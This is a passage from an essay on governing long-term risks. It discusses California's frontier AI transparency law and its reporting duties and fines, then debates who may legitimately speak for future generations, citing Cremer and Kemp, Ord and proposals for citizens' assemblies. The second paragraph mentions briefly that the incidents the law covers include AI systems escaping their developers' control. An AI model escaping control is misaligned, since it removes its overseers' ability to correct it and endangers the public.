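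California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, shows how short the time horizon of such rules can be. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to review them at least once a year. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

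Companies can comply with these rules without forecasting the next century. The rules could still reduce a permanent risk, because the incidents they cover include AI systems escaping their developers' control. Like the Welsh Act, the Californian one relies mostly on reporting duties and gives the state no general power to stop a release. But it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of the companies with the heaviest duties. Its main long-run gap is that some permanent harms might never involve a single incident. For example, a company or government could gradually gain unchallengeable power without injuring 50 people at once.

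### Who may speak for the unborn?

Nobody can ask future generations what they want, so anyone who claims to represent them is representing a theory of what they will want. Future generations can never vote that person out. A government might also use their interests as a pretext for mass surveillance, or a company might use them as a pretext for rules that hurt its competitors. The more future lives are at stake, the easier it is to dismiss any objection from people alive today.

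In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make a similar case against the dominant approach to studying existential risk. They argue that it combines strong longtermism, the total view and transhumanism (the view that developing beyond our present biology is valuable), and that few people are likely to hold all three. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes utilitarianism. The main research centres are at Oxford, at Cambridge and around San Francisco, and they get a disproportionate share of their money from very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view may be correct, but they argue that it is dangerous to give a small and powerful minority so much influence over everyone's fate.

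People's values can affect which policies they favor for preventing catastrophe. Ord recommends research on making advanced AI safe, but Cremer and Kemp point out that people who value advanced technology less might prefer to delay or stop it. Bostrom has argued that preventing catastrophe might require surveillance everywhere, which some people would consider a catastrophe too. Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" about what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that we cannot tell whether humanity's potential is safe until we have decided what that potential is.

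The usual reply is that present voters already bind later ones without their consent. Each generation passes on its debts, constitutions and nuclear waste, and it cannot bring back the species it destroys. Without a guardian, the unborn still have no say, and the choice stays with people who benefit from a risk and will be dead before the harm arrives.

This is a good reason for somebody to speak for later people, but it does not show that any particular spokesperson is right. A child's guardian answers to a court, and the child may grow up and complain. The unborn have no such protection, so the case for a guardian is strongest where almost any later person would agree with the guardian, whatever their values. Later people will want clean water and the power to remove a bad government, but it is much less clear that they will regret a failure to settle other stars. Cremer and Kemp expect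 most people to agree that we should avoid extinction, but to disagree far more about which futures are worth protecting.

The objection is also much stronger against a power to block than against a duty to report. Elected politicians can ignore a commissioner's foolish advice, but if an unelected chamber vetoes a hospital budget for the sake of people in the year 3000, living patients suffer and cannot vote the chamber out.

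Random selection would make it harder for a small group to take over, and the critics and reformers partly agree on giving ordinary people a role. Cremer and Kemp want them to deliberate about which risks are worth taking, and John and MacAskill's futures assembly would do something similar. But its members would depend on experts for information, and if most of those experts shared the same outlook and donors, their views could dominate. Members might also disappoint longtermists by ranking extinction below issues such as healthcare, as Americans did in Coleman and colleagues' survey. John and MacAskill expect that giving members an explicit duty to later generations would make a difference, but no government has tried an assembly like theirs.

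If a constitution made an upper house for future people almost impossible to abolish, the voters of 2200 it was meant to serve would have to live with a chamber designed by people long dead. Requiring each generation to renew it would give those voters a choice, but each renewal would also let a hostile government abolish it, as Israel abolished its commissioner for future generations.
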